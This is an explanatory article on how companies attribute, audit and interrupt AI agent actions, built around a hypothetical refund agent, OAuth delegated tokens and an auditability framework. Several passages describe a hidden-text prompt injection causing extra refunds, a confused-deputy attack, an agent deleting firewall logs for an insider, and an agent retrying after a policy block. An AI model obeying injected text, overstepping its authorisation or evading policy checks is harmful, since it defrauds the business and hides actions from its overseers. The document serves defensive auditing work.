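# Attributing, auditing and interrupting AI agent actions within a company's own logs and institutional memory

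## AI agents at work in a business and the records a business keeps

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Companies use agents for work that employees used to do in business applications, such as answering customers, correcting records and paying refunds. Companies already record this work in logs and tickets, which were designed for people and for programs with fixed behaviour. When an agent does something wrong, the company has to rely mostly on those records to investigate it.

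AI agents differ from other AI systems in their ability to act. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) contrasts image classifiers, which only produce an output, with language models that have tools and could book a holiday or send an email for a user. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that OpenAI published in December 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues treat being agentic as a matter of degree. They consider a system more agentic the better it can adapt and reach complex goals with little direct supervision. For record-keeping, it is enough to ask whether the system can change anything in a business application. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) list deleting files, sending messages and issuing payments among the things that agents already do.

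It is hard to know how common this is in ordinary companies. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* cites a Google Cloud survey of 3,466 senior business leaders, in which more than half reported deploying agents and 39% reported having more than ten in production. Google sells infrastructure for running agents, and the respondents were executives describing their own firms. The survey is decent evidence that agents are widespread, but weak evidence of how much they do unsupervised.

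### From the model to the payment system

In a hypothetical example, an online shop uses an AI agent for customer support. A customer complains that a £620 coffee machine arrived broken. The agent reads the complaint, looks up the order, refunds the £620 through the payment system and writes a note on the support ticket.

The model cannot move money. It takes in text and puts out text, and the software around it, the agent runtime, does everything else. The refund happens roughly like this:

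1. The runtime assembles the model's input: the shop's standing instructions, the complaint, the results of earlier steps, and a list of the available tools with the values each one accepts.
2. The model returns a tool call, which is a piece of structured text that names the refund tool, the order number and the amount.
3. The runtime checks the call against whatever limits the shop has set and turns it into an ordinary request to the payment system. At this point it attaches a credential, typically a key or token from a store that the model has no access to.
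4. The payment system checks that the credential is valid and carries permission to make refunds. It then pays the money, writes an entry in its own log and returns a refund number.
5. The runtime adds that result to the model's input, and the model chooses the next action, in this case the note on the ticket.

The payment system takes part only in the fourth step, when it receives a credential and an amount. Unless somebody has built the runtime to send more, it doesn't receive the complaint, the prompt or any indication that a model was involved. A refund from the agent and a refund from a clerk can therefore leave identical entries if both use the same login. The agent may have its own login, share a service account (a login that belongs to software) with other programs, or act under an employee's permissions. This choice largely determines how far the entry can be traced back to a person.

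More than one company is usually involved in the process. Shavit and colleagues distinguish the model developer, the system deployer and the user. The deployer builds and runs the system around the model and routes its calls to tools, while the user starts the agent and gives it a goal. In one of their examples, OpenAI supplies the model and the infrastructure for a scheduling assistant and another firm builds the app, so the two share the deployer's role. The shop could easily be in that position, with a software vendor hosting the runtime and holding part of the record on its own servers. The user is also hard to identify here, because the customer's message started the agent but the shop decided what the agent was for.

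### The records a company already has

The Government of Canada's *Event Logging Guidance* begins by noting that every operating system, application and network device writes event logs. A company therefore usually has some records. The difficulty is that different departments keep them for different purposes, and few people read more than one or two kinds.

Sign-in logs show which accounts gained access, when and from where. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, guidance on which logs a security team should collect first, includes successful and failed sign-ins, new accounts, password resets and changes to group membership. IT administrators check these logs when an employee cannot sign in, and security staff check them when an account shows unusual activity. An agent may barely appear in them. If its runtime holds a fixed key from the payment provider,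 the refund never passes through the shop's own sign-in system.

Business applications keep their own audit logs of who changed what. Finance staff use the payment log to reconcile accounts or answer a disputed charge, support managers check an order's history when a customer complains, and auditors sample both. The quality of these logs varies widely, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that applications on cloud services may each have their own log format or no log at all.

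Infrastructure logs record activity beneath the applications, such as network connections, programs starting on a server and the creation of virtual machines. Engineers open them when something is slow or broken. Much of this material is telemetry, operational data exported for debugging, and nobody guarantees that it is complete. It could show that the runtime's server connected to the payment provider at 10:14, but it would normally not show the £620, because the connection is encrypted.

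Security teams copy selected logs into a central store, usually a security information and event management (SIEM) product. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), such a product gathers log data, compares it with a baseline of normal activity and alerts staff to anything unusual. Analysts also run queries on a schedule or during investigations. None of this works until someone reconciles the log formats, since one source may label a field "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress".

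The Australian Signals Directorate strongly discourages companies from using a SIEM as the central store for all their logs. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave similar advice in a reference architecture of August 2026. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* reports that CISA considers sending everything to one platform costly and brittle, and warns that detail will be lost if only the processed copy is kept. This advice is sensible for catching intruders, but it means that the shop's payment entry may never reach the security team. Even if it did, a £620 refund under a valid login would be unlikely to raise an alert.

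The rules behind the CISA document also focus on intruders. Vought (2026), *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, a memorandum from the White House budget office, sets two objectives for US federal agencies: live monitoring, typically by a security operations centre, and forensic investigation after a known or suspected compromise. Agencies must collect logs that let them determine the identity behind an operation and which items were accessed, changed or destroyed. They must keep those logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. These rules do not bind a shop, though CISA encourages organisations outside the federal government to use its architecture as a benchmark. The memorandum's AI requirements concern the use of AI to help with monitoring and investigation. It was not written to address an agent that makes a bad decision while staying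 within its permissions.

People also write records for each other. A support ticket holds the complaint and the replies, and the next employee to deal with that customer reads it. A change ticket holds the proposal to give the agent a refund tool and the name of whoever approved it. A manager or auditor may read it months later to find out why the agent can issue refunds. Together with incident reviews and what staff remember, these tickets make up a company's institutional memory. The written records are mostly free text, and a refund number appears in them only if somebody thought to include it.

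An agent adds one new record, a transcript of the prompts, responses and tool calls in its session. Its readers are usually developers, who generally read it when the agent has misbehaved. TechTarget recommends that an AI audit log record the user or agent, the model version, the time, the input, the tool calls and whether each action succeeded. An agent's transcript may well lack some of these.

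For the refund, the shop could expect to find something like the following.

| Record | Entry that the refund would normally leave |
|---|---|
| Sign-in log | The agent's login gained access from the runtime's server; nothing, if the runtime uses a fixed key |
| Order system | The agent's login opened the order; often nothing, because many applications log changes and not look-ups |
| Payment system | Refund of £620 against the original payment, with the time, the refund number and the login |
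| Support ticket | The complaint, then a short note that the machine arrived broken and the refund has gone out |
| Infrastructure logs | Connections from the runtime's server to the business applications, with times |
| Central log store | Copies of the sign-in and connection entries; the payment entry only if the shop chose to send it |
| Change approvals | Nothing about this refund; an older approval of the agent's access to the refund tool |
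| Agent transcript | The complaint as the model received it, each tool call with its values, and each result |

### Attribution, auditability and interruption

Attribution means establishing which agent acted, on whose behalf and under whose authority. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to judge its actions afterwards. Interruption is a deliberate halt to an agent's activity by someone entitled to order it. A company can have any one of these without the others, which is easy to miss because people tend to group them together as "oversight".

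Suppose the refund was a mistake because the customer's photograph showed a different machine. The shop can attribute the refund, since the payment log records a login that only the support agent uses, and the shop's files link that login to the head of support, who authorised it. But the shop deletes transcripts and attachments after a week, and anyone can edit the ticket. By the time finance queries the payment, nobody can establish what information the agent had or whether the refund was due. The head of support also cannot stop the agent without phoning the vendor and waiting.

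Another shop keeps protected copies of the complaint, the photograph, the order, the refund rules and the payment. A reviewer can use these to show that the refund broke the rules, so the action can be audited. But three agents share the service account used for the payment, and the shop cannot tell which one made it. The shop also has no way to stop any of them.

Nian and colleagues would not accept that second shop as auditable, because they make responsibility one of five conditions for an auditable system. They argue that a verdict is incomplete if it names nobody. They also distinguish auditability, a property of the system, from auditing, the work of reconstructing and checking what happened, and from accountability, the goal of both. Their definition is reasonable, but the narrower usage is more useful inside a company because unclear responsibility and missing records need different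 repairs. Separate logins fix the first, and longer retention fixes the second. Their own argument supports this separation, since they hold that a record can be good enough to check whether a policy was followed and still fail to link a delegated action to its source.

A business can also interrupt an agent without first attributing or auditing its actions. If a supervisor notices a run of odd refunds and disables the shared login, the payments stop at once. She does not need to know which agent was responsible, and if the transcripts are gone she may never find out. Interruptions range from pausing one task to withdrawing every credential, but none of these recovers the £620. The shop needs a compensating action to do that, such as charging the customer again.

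### Where the terms come from

Attributability and interruptibility were two of the seven practices that Shavit and colleagues proposed in 2023. For attributability, they suggested giving each agent instance a unique identifier, comparable to a business registration, that can be traced to the person behind it. A bank or tool provider could demand the identifier before a high-stakes transaction. The proposal had little to do with a company's internal logs and was aimed at cases such as a criminal using an agent to scam a stranger. Interruptibility included both shutting an agent down and halting one category of action, for instance by revoking its access to financial credentials. They recognized that stopping an agent mid-task can cause problems. If an agent is stopped after sending two of the invitations to a five-person meeting, two people will expect a meeting that may not happen. They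 suggested that agents prepare a fallback in advance, such as an automatic message to those two people.

Shavit and colleagues proposed a ledger of the agent's actions for the user to inspect, as a lighter alternative to approving each step. This was the closest they came to auditability, which was not one of their seven practices. They added that actions users can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. The paper reports no tests of the practices and lists open questions about each one.

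Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew up the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The third of the report's ten principles is auditability, which requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and check an agent's "decisions and actions", both while it runs and afterwards. Traceable identity and interruptibility are separate principles on the same list. The report calls its findings exploratory. It describes convergence between published frameworks and developers' documents, which does not show that agents in use meet the standard.

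Recording an agent's decisions is much more demanding than keeping a ledger. The shop's payment system, which was there long before the agent, records that £620 went out. Bengio and colleagues want the agent's log to capture how it broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced the outcome. They make the agent's developer responsible for building the log, and the deployer responsible for configuring and protecting it.

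## Attribution of an action to an agent and the people behind it

Most business applications record who made a change in a single field, usually labelled "user", which holds the login the application accepted. This worked well enough while employees made changes by hand. If a clerk's login was on a refund, she had normally decided on the refund, entered it and had permission to do so, and her manager knew whom to ask about it. When an agent makes the change, different people and programs fill those roles, but the field still holds only one login.

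An investigator needs to know which program acted, who asked for the action, who authorised it and who is responsible for the result. Suppose Maya, a support clerk, opens the complaint about the coffee machine and tells the agent to deal with it. The program that acted is one session of the support agent, running a particular version of the model. Maya asked for the action. The head of support authorised refunds in general when she approved the agent's access to the refund tool, but quite possibly nobody authorised this one. Responsibility depends on job descriptions, contracts and sometimes the law, so a log can provide evidence about who is responsible but cannot settle the question.

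A user who asks for a result has also not necessarily authorised every step towards it. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed an ABC News report about an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period and took another customer off a waiting list. These actions achieved what the user had requested, but the user had not explicitly approved them and the assistant could not undo them. If the gym's log held only the member's account name, it would attribute the changes to someone who had only wanted a class.

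### The refund under four kinds of credential

Whichever credential the agent runtime attaches, the payment entry holds the same amount, time and refund number. Only the "user" field differs.

| Credential | "User" in the payment entry | Which program acted | Who asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's own login | maya | None, or any program with her access | Probably Maya |
| Shared service account | support-service | One of the programs that share the account | Unknown |
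| The agent's own login | support-agent | The support agent | Unknown |
| Delegated token | maya, with support-agent as the acting party | The support agent | Maya, according to the token |

If the runtime uses Maya's login, the log makes it look as though "user X did Y", in the words of *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, a blog post from Auth0, which sells login software. An investigator can conclude that somebody or something with access to Maya's account made the refund, but not that Maya knew about it. If the payment log keeps network addresses and the request came from the runtime's server, the agent probably sent it. Otherwise Maya may have to prove that she didn't make the refund.

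When a refund comes from a shared service account, the investigator can probably rule out that someone made it by hand, but has to find out which programs hold the account's key. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national cyber agencies, warns that attackers can steal keys when organisations share them between agents, never change them or protect them poorly. A refund made with a stolen key would leave the same log entry as one made by the agent. A shared account also makes an agent harder to stop, because disabling the account stops every program that uses it.

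The agent's own login identifies the agent, if nobody has stolen its key, but it does not identify Maya. It may not identify the session either, since a busy shop could have fifty conversations running under the same login. The investigator then has to match the payment to a ticket or transcript by time and amount.

The delegated token is the best of these arrangements and the only one that puts both Maya and the agent in the entry. But it shows only that Maya's session gave the agent permission to make refunds during some period, not that she asked for this refund. None of the four entries includes the head of support.

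### How a delegated token works

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving one application limited access to another. The application presents a token, usually a signed piece of data that identifies a person or program, and a service known as the authorization server issues these tokens. Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, set out an extension, RFC 8693, through which a program can trade one token for another. It was meant for ordinary software services that call each other, but it fits agents fairly well. For the refund, the exchange would go like this:

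1. Maya signs in to the support application, and the runtime receives a token with Maya as its subject. The runtime also holds a token that identifies the support agent.
2. The runtime sends both to the authorization server, Maya's as the "subject token" and the agent's as the "actor token". It specifies the payment system as the place where it will use the new token, and it can ask for a narrow permission, such as refunds only.
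3. The server validates both tokens and applies the shop's policy. Maya's token may include a "may_act" claim, a statement that this agent is allowed to act for her, which the server can check.
4. The server issues a new token with Maya in its "sub" (subject) claim and the agent in its "act" (actor) claim. Stripped of everything else, it reads `{"sub": "maya", "act": {"sub": "support-agent"}}`.
5. The runtime sends this token to the payment system with the refund request. The payment system checks it, pays the money and writes its log entry.

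The payment system can tell the agent from Maya only if the runtime sends the actor token in the second step. Without it, the server can only issue a token for Maya, which the standard also allows and calls impersonation. Even when the runtime sends both tokens, the server's policy determines whether the new one will contain both identities. A company that uses token exchange may therefore still have logs that show only people.

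The payment system also has to record the "act" claim, because RFC 8693 covers the token request and response but not what the receiving application logs. An older application could accept the token, ignore the claim and write "maya" in its "user" field.

If no employee is involved, as when the customer's message starts the agent directly, the shop has no one like Maya to name in the token. It could name the head of support, who knows nothing about this customer, or let the agent act on its own behalf. The second choice is more honest, but the log entry is no better than one from the agent's own login.

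Tokens can also record a chain of delegation. In Jones's example, a service receives a user's request from another service and has to call a third to complete it. It exchanges the token it received for a new one, in which the user is still the subject, the service itself is the current actor, and the earlier service is in a second "act" claim inside the first. If Maya's support agent passed the refund to a separate payments agent, the token would contain `{"sub": "maya", "act": {"sub": "payments-agent", "act": {"sub": "support-agent"}}}`. Each earlier actor is nested inside the one that came after it.

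RFC 8693 treats the earlier actors in this history as "informational only", so a system that receives the token must decide on access using only the main claims and the current actor. The payment system therefore is not allowed to refuse a refund because an untrusted agent appears further down the chain. A mistake in the history also causes no failure, so people have little reason to notice it before an investigation. The "act" claims identify the parties but have no place for the instructions one gave another. An agent that exchanges its token twice can appear in the chain twice, so counting the names can overstate the number of parties involved.

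Two Internet-Drafts from 2026, which are working proposals and not adopted standards, describe gaps in the existing OAuth standards for delegation. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating a delegation path over several exchanges, so the chain may break where one company hands over to another even if both follow the standard. They propose six profiles, ranging from disclosing the full chain to disclosing only the actor. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, adds that the existing standards do not define how to classify an actor by type. An "act" claim that contains "support-agent" is clear only because somebody chose a helpful name. McGuinness's draft expires on 1 November 2026 and Prasad's on 17 December.

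Researchers have also proposed identities that carry more information than a login name. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggested agent identifiers, which would tell another party that it is dealing with an agent and could include details such as who developed and deployed the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a design built on OAuth and a related sign-in standard. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and in a third, the delegation token, the user authorises that agent to act within stated limits. An investigator would then have evidence of both who Maya was and what she permitted. That evidence would show only that she permitted a type of action, unless the shop made her authorise each refund separately.

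### What companies use at present

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, on how organisations identify their agents. The survey received 228 online responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

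When asked how an agent's identity typically appears when it performs an action, 52% of respondents chose an application or workload identity, meaning a login for a running program. Another 43% chose a shared or generic service account, 36% a dedicated identity for the agent and 31% a human user's identity, while 12% were unsure. These figures total 174%, so many respondents must have chosen more than one answer. They show how many organisations use each arrangement somewhere, but not how many agents work under it. A firm with forty agents on their own logins and one on a clerk's login would count under both dedicated and human identities. The results therefore don't support Baron's heading for them, "Most AI Agents Do Not Operate as Distinct Identities". It is also unclear whether a workload identity counts as distinct, as it could cover a single agent or a server that runs several.

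In the survey behind the Cloud Security Alliance's report, 32% of respondents said they could "very clearly" distinguish the actions of AI agents from those of people. The press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), gives the survey's best-known number, the 68% who cannot clearly distinguish them. That number is weaker than it sounds because it counts everyone else, including anyone who gave a milder yes. Both the press release and the report's own summary drop the word "very".

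In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the underlying context or initiator, though only 25% agreed strongly. This is hard to reconcile with the headline finding that two-thirds can't tell agents from people. Respondents may have meant that they could trace an action once they knew an agent was behind it, or they may have been optimistic. Nobody asked them to trace a log entry, so both results measure confidence more than ability.

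Some of the survey's answers about agent identity may also come from organisations that have no agents. Baron reports that 18% of organisations use no agents, and that 15% do not use them in production. The press release restates the second figure as 85% that do use them in production, which cannot be true of the same respondents if 18% have no agents. The sample of 228 was not random, and even a random one would leave a margin of error of about six percentage points on the 32%. I would trust the survey to show that mixed arrangements, including shared accounts and borrowed human logins, are common, but I wouldn't rely on any single percentage.

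When an agent does something unintended, 28% of respondents hold the security or IT team responsible, 25% the developers and 18% the business or product owner. Another 9% share the responsibility between teams, and 15% are unsure. Only 6% hold the person who started the agent responsible, yet 31% let agents work under a person's login, which puts that person's name in the log. In many of those organisations, the "user" field probably identifies someone the organisation would not hold responsible.

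### Official guidance and its status

CISA (2026) announced the six-agency guidance on 1 May 2026. CISA wrote it with the US National Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre, and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the guidance advises companies to give agents distinct identities and authenticate their interactions continuously. The agencies want companies to do this within their existing security frameworks rather than treat AI as a separate discipline.

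They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A refund agent is a borderline case, and many companies already use agents for riskier tasks. In Baron's survey, 41% of respondents reported agents in infrastructure or IT operations. The guidance sets no legal duties, but it is current, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) urged organisations to review it again in July. The examples in the guidance are invented, so they illustrate how attribution can fail but not how often it does.

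The US standards institute, NIST, is at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outline a project to apply existing identity standards, possibly including OAuth, to agents in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. They want access systems to distinguish agents from people, and agents to be linked to specific users so that somebody remains accountable. The project would cover agents inside an enterprise but not external agents from untrusted sources, at least initially. Much of the paper consists of questions, such as how to handle "on behalf of" delegation and how to tie an agent's actions back to a human authorisation.

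The comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April 2026. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session description, reports over 600 formal responses. In a post about poor identity practices that drew on those comments, NIST remarked that many of the problems have affected identity management for decades. That seems right, at least for shared accounts and keys that never change. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper used "AI". It has a summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. The page lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments" and still describes it as potential. The intended product is a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial technology. A company like the shop would need such a guide, but NIST has not yet committed to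 producing one.

### Where a unique agent identity is not enough

In Baron's survey, 45% of respondents chose clear separation between agent and human identities as among the things that would most help them expand their use of agents safely. Separate identities would help a company establish which agent's credential was used to make the refund and, with a delegated token, usually whose session it came from. Some ordinary incidents would remain unexplained even with this information.

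Suppose the customer's complaint contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to refund her last ten orders as well. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The agent obeys, and the payment log now contains ten more refunds with Maya as the subject and the support agent as the actor. The identities are correct, but the entries omit the person whose instruction the agent followed, so Maya appears to have requested the refunds even though she never saw the instruction.

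The six agencies describe a more damaging case, in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. Because these actions take place under the agent's trusted identity, the audit logs "appear legitimate" and staff take longer to detect the attack. The agencies call this a confused deputy, a high-privilege program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its access. To find the attacker, an investigator needs to know what the agent read before it acted. Booth and colleagues list tracking prompts and data sources as an area of interest, separate from identity.

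In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch on all devices and to clean up the firewall logs. The insider does not belong to the privileged IT group, but the agent has broad write access and deletes the logs. With a delegated token, the system that held the logs would have received the insider's identity along with the agent's and could have refused the deletion. Delegated tokens are therefore a good defence against employees who misuse an agent through their own accounts, but they do much less against a stranger whose text reaches the agent.

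Delegation between agents can also make it hard to tell which agent caused a mistake. Suppose Maya's support agent tells the payments agent to "refund the order", and the payments agent refunds the full £660, including £40 for a bag of coffee that arrived in perfect condition. If the payments agent uses its own login, the log identifies only that agent. A nested token would improve on this by tracing the refund back through the support agent to Maya, but the investigator still couldn't tell whether the support agent gave a careless instruction or the payments agent misread a careful one. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) call each handover between agents a potential accountability gap and argue that organisations rarely assign accountability explicitly along such chains.

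The fault may lie with an earlier agent than the one that made the final tool call. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent produces false output after a partial failure, and later agents accept it as true. An agent may also create short-lived sub-agents for parts of a task. If these use the parent's credential, the log does not show that they existed.

An approval step adds another person's name to the record but doesn't show what that person knew. Suppose the shop requires a supervisor, Daniel, to approve any refund over £500. Auth0 recommends Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication for cases like this. The agent's software requests permission, Daniel receives a prompt on his phone, and the agent gets a usable token only if he accepts. The identity log then contains separate events for the request and for its approval, refusal or expiry. From these, the shop can see who authorised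 this particular refund, which the other entries didn't show.

But Daniel may have tapped "approve" on the bus, after forty similar prompts that day, without opening the photograph. The log would be the same if he had studied the photograph for ten minutes. A stronger digital signature would make it harder for him to deny the tap but would not show whether he had read the request. In Baron's survey, 53% of respondents reported human approval or review for sensitive agent actions, but the survey did not measure how careful the reviews were. Auth0 suggests reserving approvals for actions such as sending money or exporting customer data, which should reduce the number of prompts. If the shop sends Daniel more requests than he can read, whoever designed the process deserves some of the blame, but the payment log does not record who that was.

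## What a record must contain for an audit

Even if the records named Maya, the agent and Daniel, an auditor would still have most of her work to do. She would have to find out what the agent did before the refund, whether the refund followed the shop's rules, and whether anyone has changed the records since. The fields in each log entry often matter more than the number of entries, so a company that logs a lot may still be unable to answer these questions.

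### Logging, monitoring and auditing

Logging means software records events as they happen, and monitoring means watching those events, usually to catch a problem early enough to act on it. The shop could log every refund and alert a supervisor whenever the agent makes more than twenty in an hour, and still not be able to tell whether its rules allowed the £620 refund.

Auditing means establishing that. It can succeed only if the system is auditable, which depends on what people decided to record, and how they protected the record, before anything went wrong. According to Nian and colleagues, accountability becomes possible when an auditor can use the record alone to decide whether the agent complied with each relevant rule and to trace every violation to whoever was responsible. This standard is strict, since real auditors also interview people, but by the time of the audit Daniel may have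 left the company or forgotten one approval among forty.

Debugging logs often fall well short of what an audit requires. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose an audit system for groups of AI-controlled machines. They complain that debugging logs do not establish who wrote an entry, in what order the entries were written or whether any are missing. An engineer fixing a fault can usually work without this information, but it matters much more when two companies disagree about who should pay for a mistake.

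### The five parts of an audit verdict

Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is the finding under a stated rule (either "comply" or "violate"), r is the responsible party or chain of parties, and σ is whatever protects the record from alteration. For the coffee machine, a full verdict might be that the agent refunded £620 (s) after a blocked attempt and an approval from Daniel (c), in compliance with the shop's rule on large refunds (ν), at Maya's request (r), as recorded in a signed log (σ).

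Each part of the verdict depends on a different condition, and the framework has two measures for each condition.

| Part of the verdict | Condition | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action (s) | Action recoverability | Coverage: share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Fidelity: average share of required fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Context (c) | Lifecycle coverage | Share of the phases of a task that the record reveals. Gap burden: how many steps, or how much time, the missing phases contain |
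| Finding (ν) | Policy checkability | Share of rules that an auditor can decide from the record. Delay between a violation and the point when the record reveals it |
| Responsible party (r) | Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility. Average length of the chain that the auditor can recover |
| Protection (σ) | Evidence integrity | Level of protection, from 0 to 3. Time needed to verify the record |

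The relevant actions include tool calls, database queries, file operations, approvals and handovers between agents, but not everything that happens inside the model.

Nian and colleagues argue that all five conditions are necessary because each can fail while the others hold. They also describe how the conditions depend on each other. An auditor cannot check a rule against an action missing from the record, or rely on anything in a record that somebody may have edited.

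The argument for exactly five conditions is weaker. The paper derives them from the parts of the verdict, so a different verdict would have produced a different list. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof that the list is complete. They reject some candidates for a sixth condition. Timeliness, for example, already appears as the delay in detecting a violation, and they treat privacy as a limit on how a company may collect evidence. The list is still a good checklist because it separates problems that a company would have to fix in different ways.

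### Ten actions and nine log entries

Suppose that dealing with the coffee machine takes ten actions:

1. The agent opens the support ticket.
2. It opens the customer's photograph.
3. It opens the order.
4. It looks up the customer's earlier refunds.
5. It opens the shop's refund rules.
6. It requests a refund of £660, which includes the undamaged coffee, and the runtime blocks the request.
7. Daniel approves a refund of £620 on his phone.
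8. The agent requests the £620 refund, and the payment system pays it.
9. The agent writes a note on the ticket.
10. It emails the customer.

To reconstruct an action, the auditor needs five fields: the login, the time, the values sent to the tool, the result, and whether anyone approved the action. All nine entries in the shop's log contain the login, the time and the values, but none contains the result or the approval. Daniel's approval is missing because he gave it in a separate app.

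Coverage is the share of relevant actions that were recorded, which here is 9 out of 10, or 90%. Fidelity is the average share of required fields that the recorded actions contain. Each entry has three of the five required fields, so fidelity is 60%.

Both figures slightly overstate how complete the log is. Coverage counts an action if any field about it survives, so a log that recorded only times could reach 100%. Fidelity leaves out actions that are missing altogether. A complete log of the ten actions would have fifty fields, five for each action, and this one has 27, or 54%. The overstatement can be much larger. A log with one perfect entry and nothing about the other nine actions would have 100% fidelity and 10% coverage. A company that reports either figure should report both.

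The ten actions fall into five phases: the look-ups, the blocked attempt, the approval, the payment and the closing messages. Nian and colleagues count a phase as observed only if the auditor can infer both that it happened and what kind of phase it was. The look-ups and the closing messages meet this test. The approval is missing from the log. The log contains the two refund requests, but without their results the auditor cannot tell which one the runtime blocked, or whether the customer received £1,280. Lifecycle coverage is therefore two phases out of five, or 40%, and the gap burden is three actions. Gap burden is useful alongside coverage because the number of actions in a missing phase can vary widely.

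The record should include the blocked attempt even though no money moved. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, changes the text and tries again. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent was doing routine work or getting around the policy. Similarly, the refund agent may have corrected a mistake after the block, or it may have tried different amounts until the runtime accepted one.

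An auditor who finds no approval in a log also cannot tell whether the approval never happened or the software failed to record it. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open measurement problem. They suggest that systems may have to record explicitly when each phase begins and ends.

The attribution figure depends on which credential the agent uses. If it uses its own login, which does not identify Maya, the figure is 0% because none of the ten actions has a complete chain of responsibility. A delegated token that names both Maya and the agent would complete the chain for nine actions, raising the figure to 90%. The token would still not identify the author of any hidden text in the complaint.

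### Why the £500 rule stays undecidable

The shop requires prior approval for refunds over £500. To check compliance, the auditor needs the type of action, the amount, the approval, and the times of the approval and the refund. The log shows a request for £620 and its time, but it has no approval field. The auditor therefore cannot conclude that the agent complied. She also cannot conclude that it broke the rule, because a missing field is not evidence that nobody approved the refund. Nian and colleagues call this third outcome undecidable and write it as ⊥. Daniel did approve this refund, but the shop cannot prove that it followed its rule.

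If the log had an approval field and the refund entry contained "none", the auditor could find a violation, provided she trusted the software to fill the field in. A "yes" would not be enough to show compliance, because the rule requires approval before payment and Daniel might have approved the refund an hour afterward.

The paper states the general point as a proposition. If a rule requires a certain field, and that field is missing from every recorded step that could help decide the rule, then the rule is undecidable from that record, however many events the system logs. More entries of the same kind would therefore not help the auditor with Daniel's approval.

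Nian and colleagues say that the proposition is not a deep result, since it follows almost directly from their definition of a decidable rule. It is also slightly too strict for rules that contain a condition. A £40 refund complies with the £500 rule whether or not anyone approved it, so the auditor can settle that case without an approval field. The converse also fails. If the log recorded approvals for some refunds but not for one that needed approval, the record would have the field, but the auditor still couldn't settle the case.

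Whether the rule is decidable also depends on which logs count as "the record". The app on Daniel's phone may have its own log of the approval. If the auditor obtains that log and can match its entry to this refund, the rule becomes decidable, though joining logs from different systems has its own difficulties.

The share of decidable rules depends heavily on which rules the shop writes down. Suppose it has four:

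- No refund request may exceed £1,000.
- The agent must open the order before it requests a refund.
- The shop must not refund the same item twice.
- Refunds over £500 need prior approval.

The auditor can check two of the four rules, using the values to check the limit and the times to check the order of events. She cannot check for approval, and she cannot check for double refunds because the log has no results. The shop could have found this out before it gave the agent a refund tool by listing the fields each rule requires and comparing them with a sample log entry. That exercise might take an afternoon, and it is probably the paper's most useful lesson for a company.

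A decidable rule can still produce a wrong answer. Suppose the log did contain results, but the agent made a second refund that was never logged. The log would show only one refund, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that the shop had refunded the item once. The share of decidable rules would not reveal this error.

All of this applies to structural rules, which a program can check from fields in a record. Nian and colleagues leave out rules that require judgement, such as a rule that the agent must not disclose information that could identify a customer. This exclusion is serious for the shop because its most important rule, "Refund only goods that arrived broken", requires someone to look at the photograph. A log can preserve the photograph and show that the agent opened it, but the refund could still be wrong even if all five measures were perfect.

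### When a record is good enough

In the framework, a system counts as auditable if it meets a chosen threshold on each of seven measures: coverage, fidelity, lifecycle coverage, gap burden, decidable rules, complete attribution and level of protection. The other three measures (detection delay, average chain length and the time needed to verify the record) describe how good or how laborious an audit would be.

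Nian and colleagues do not say what the thresholds should be, and they acknowledge that finding a principled way to choose them remains an open problem. A single percentage would be hard to defend because the coverage measure gives every relevant action the same weight. In the refund example, the record covers 90% of the relevant actions but omits the approval, which most auditors would rather have than the entry for the look-up of earlier refunds.

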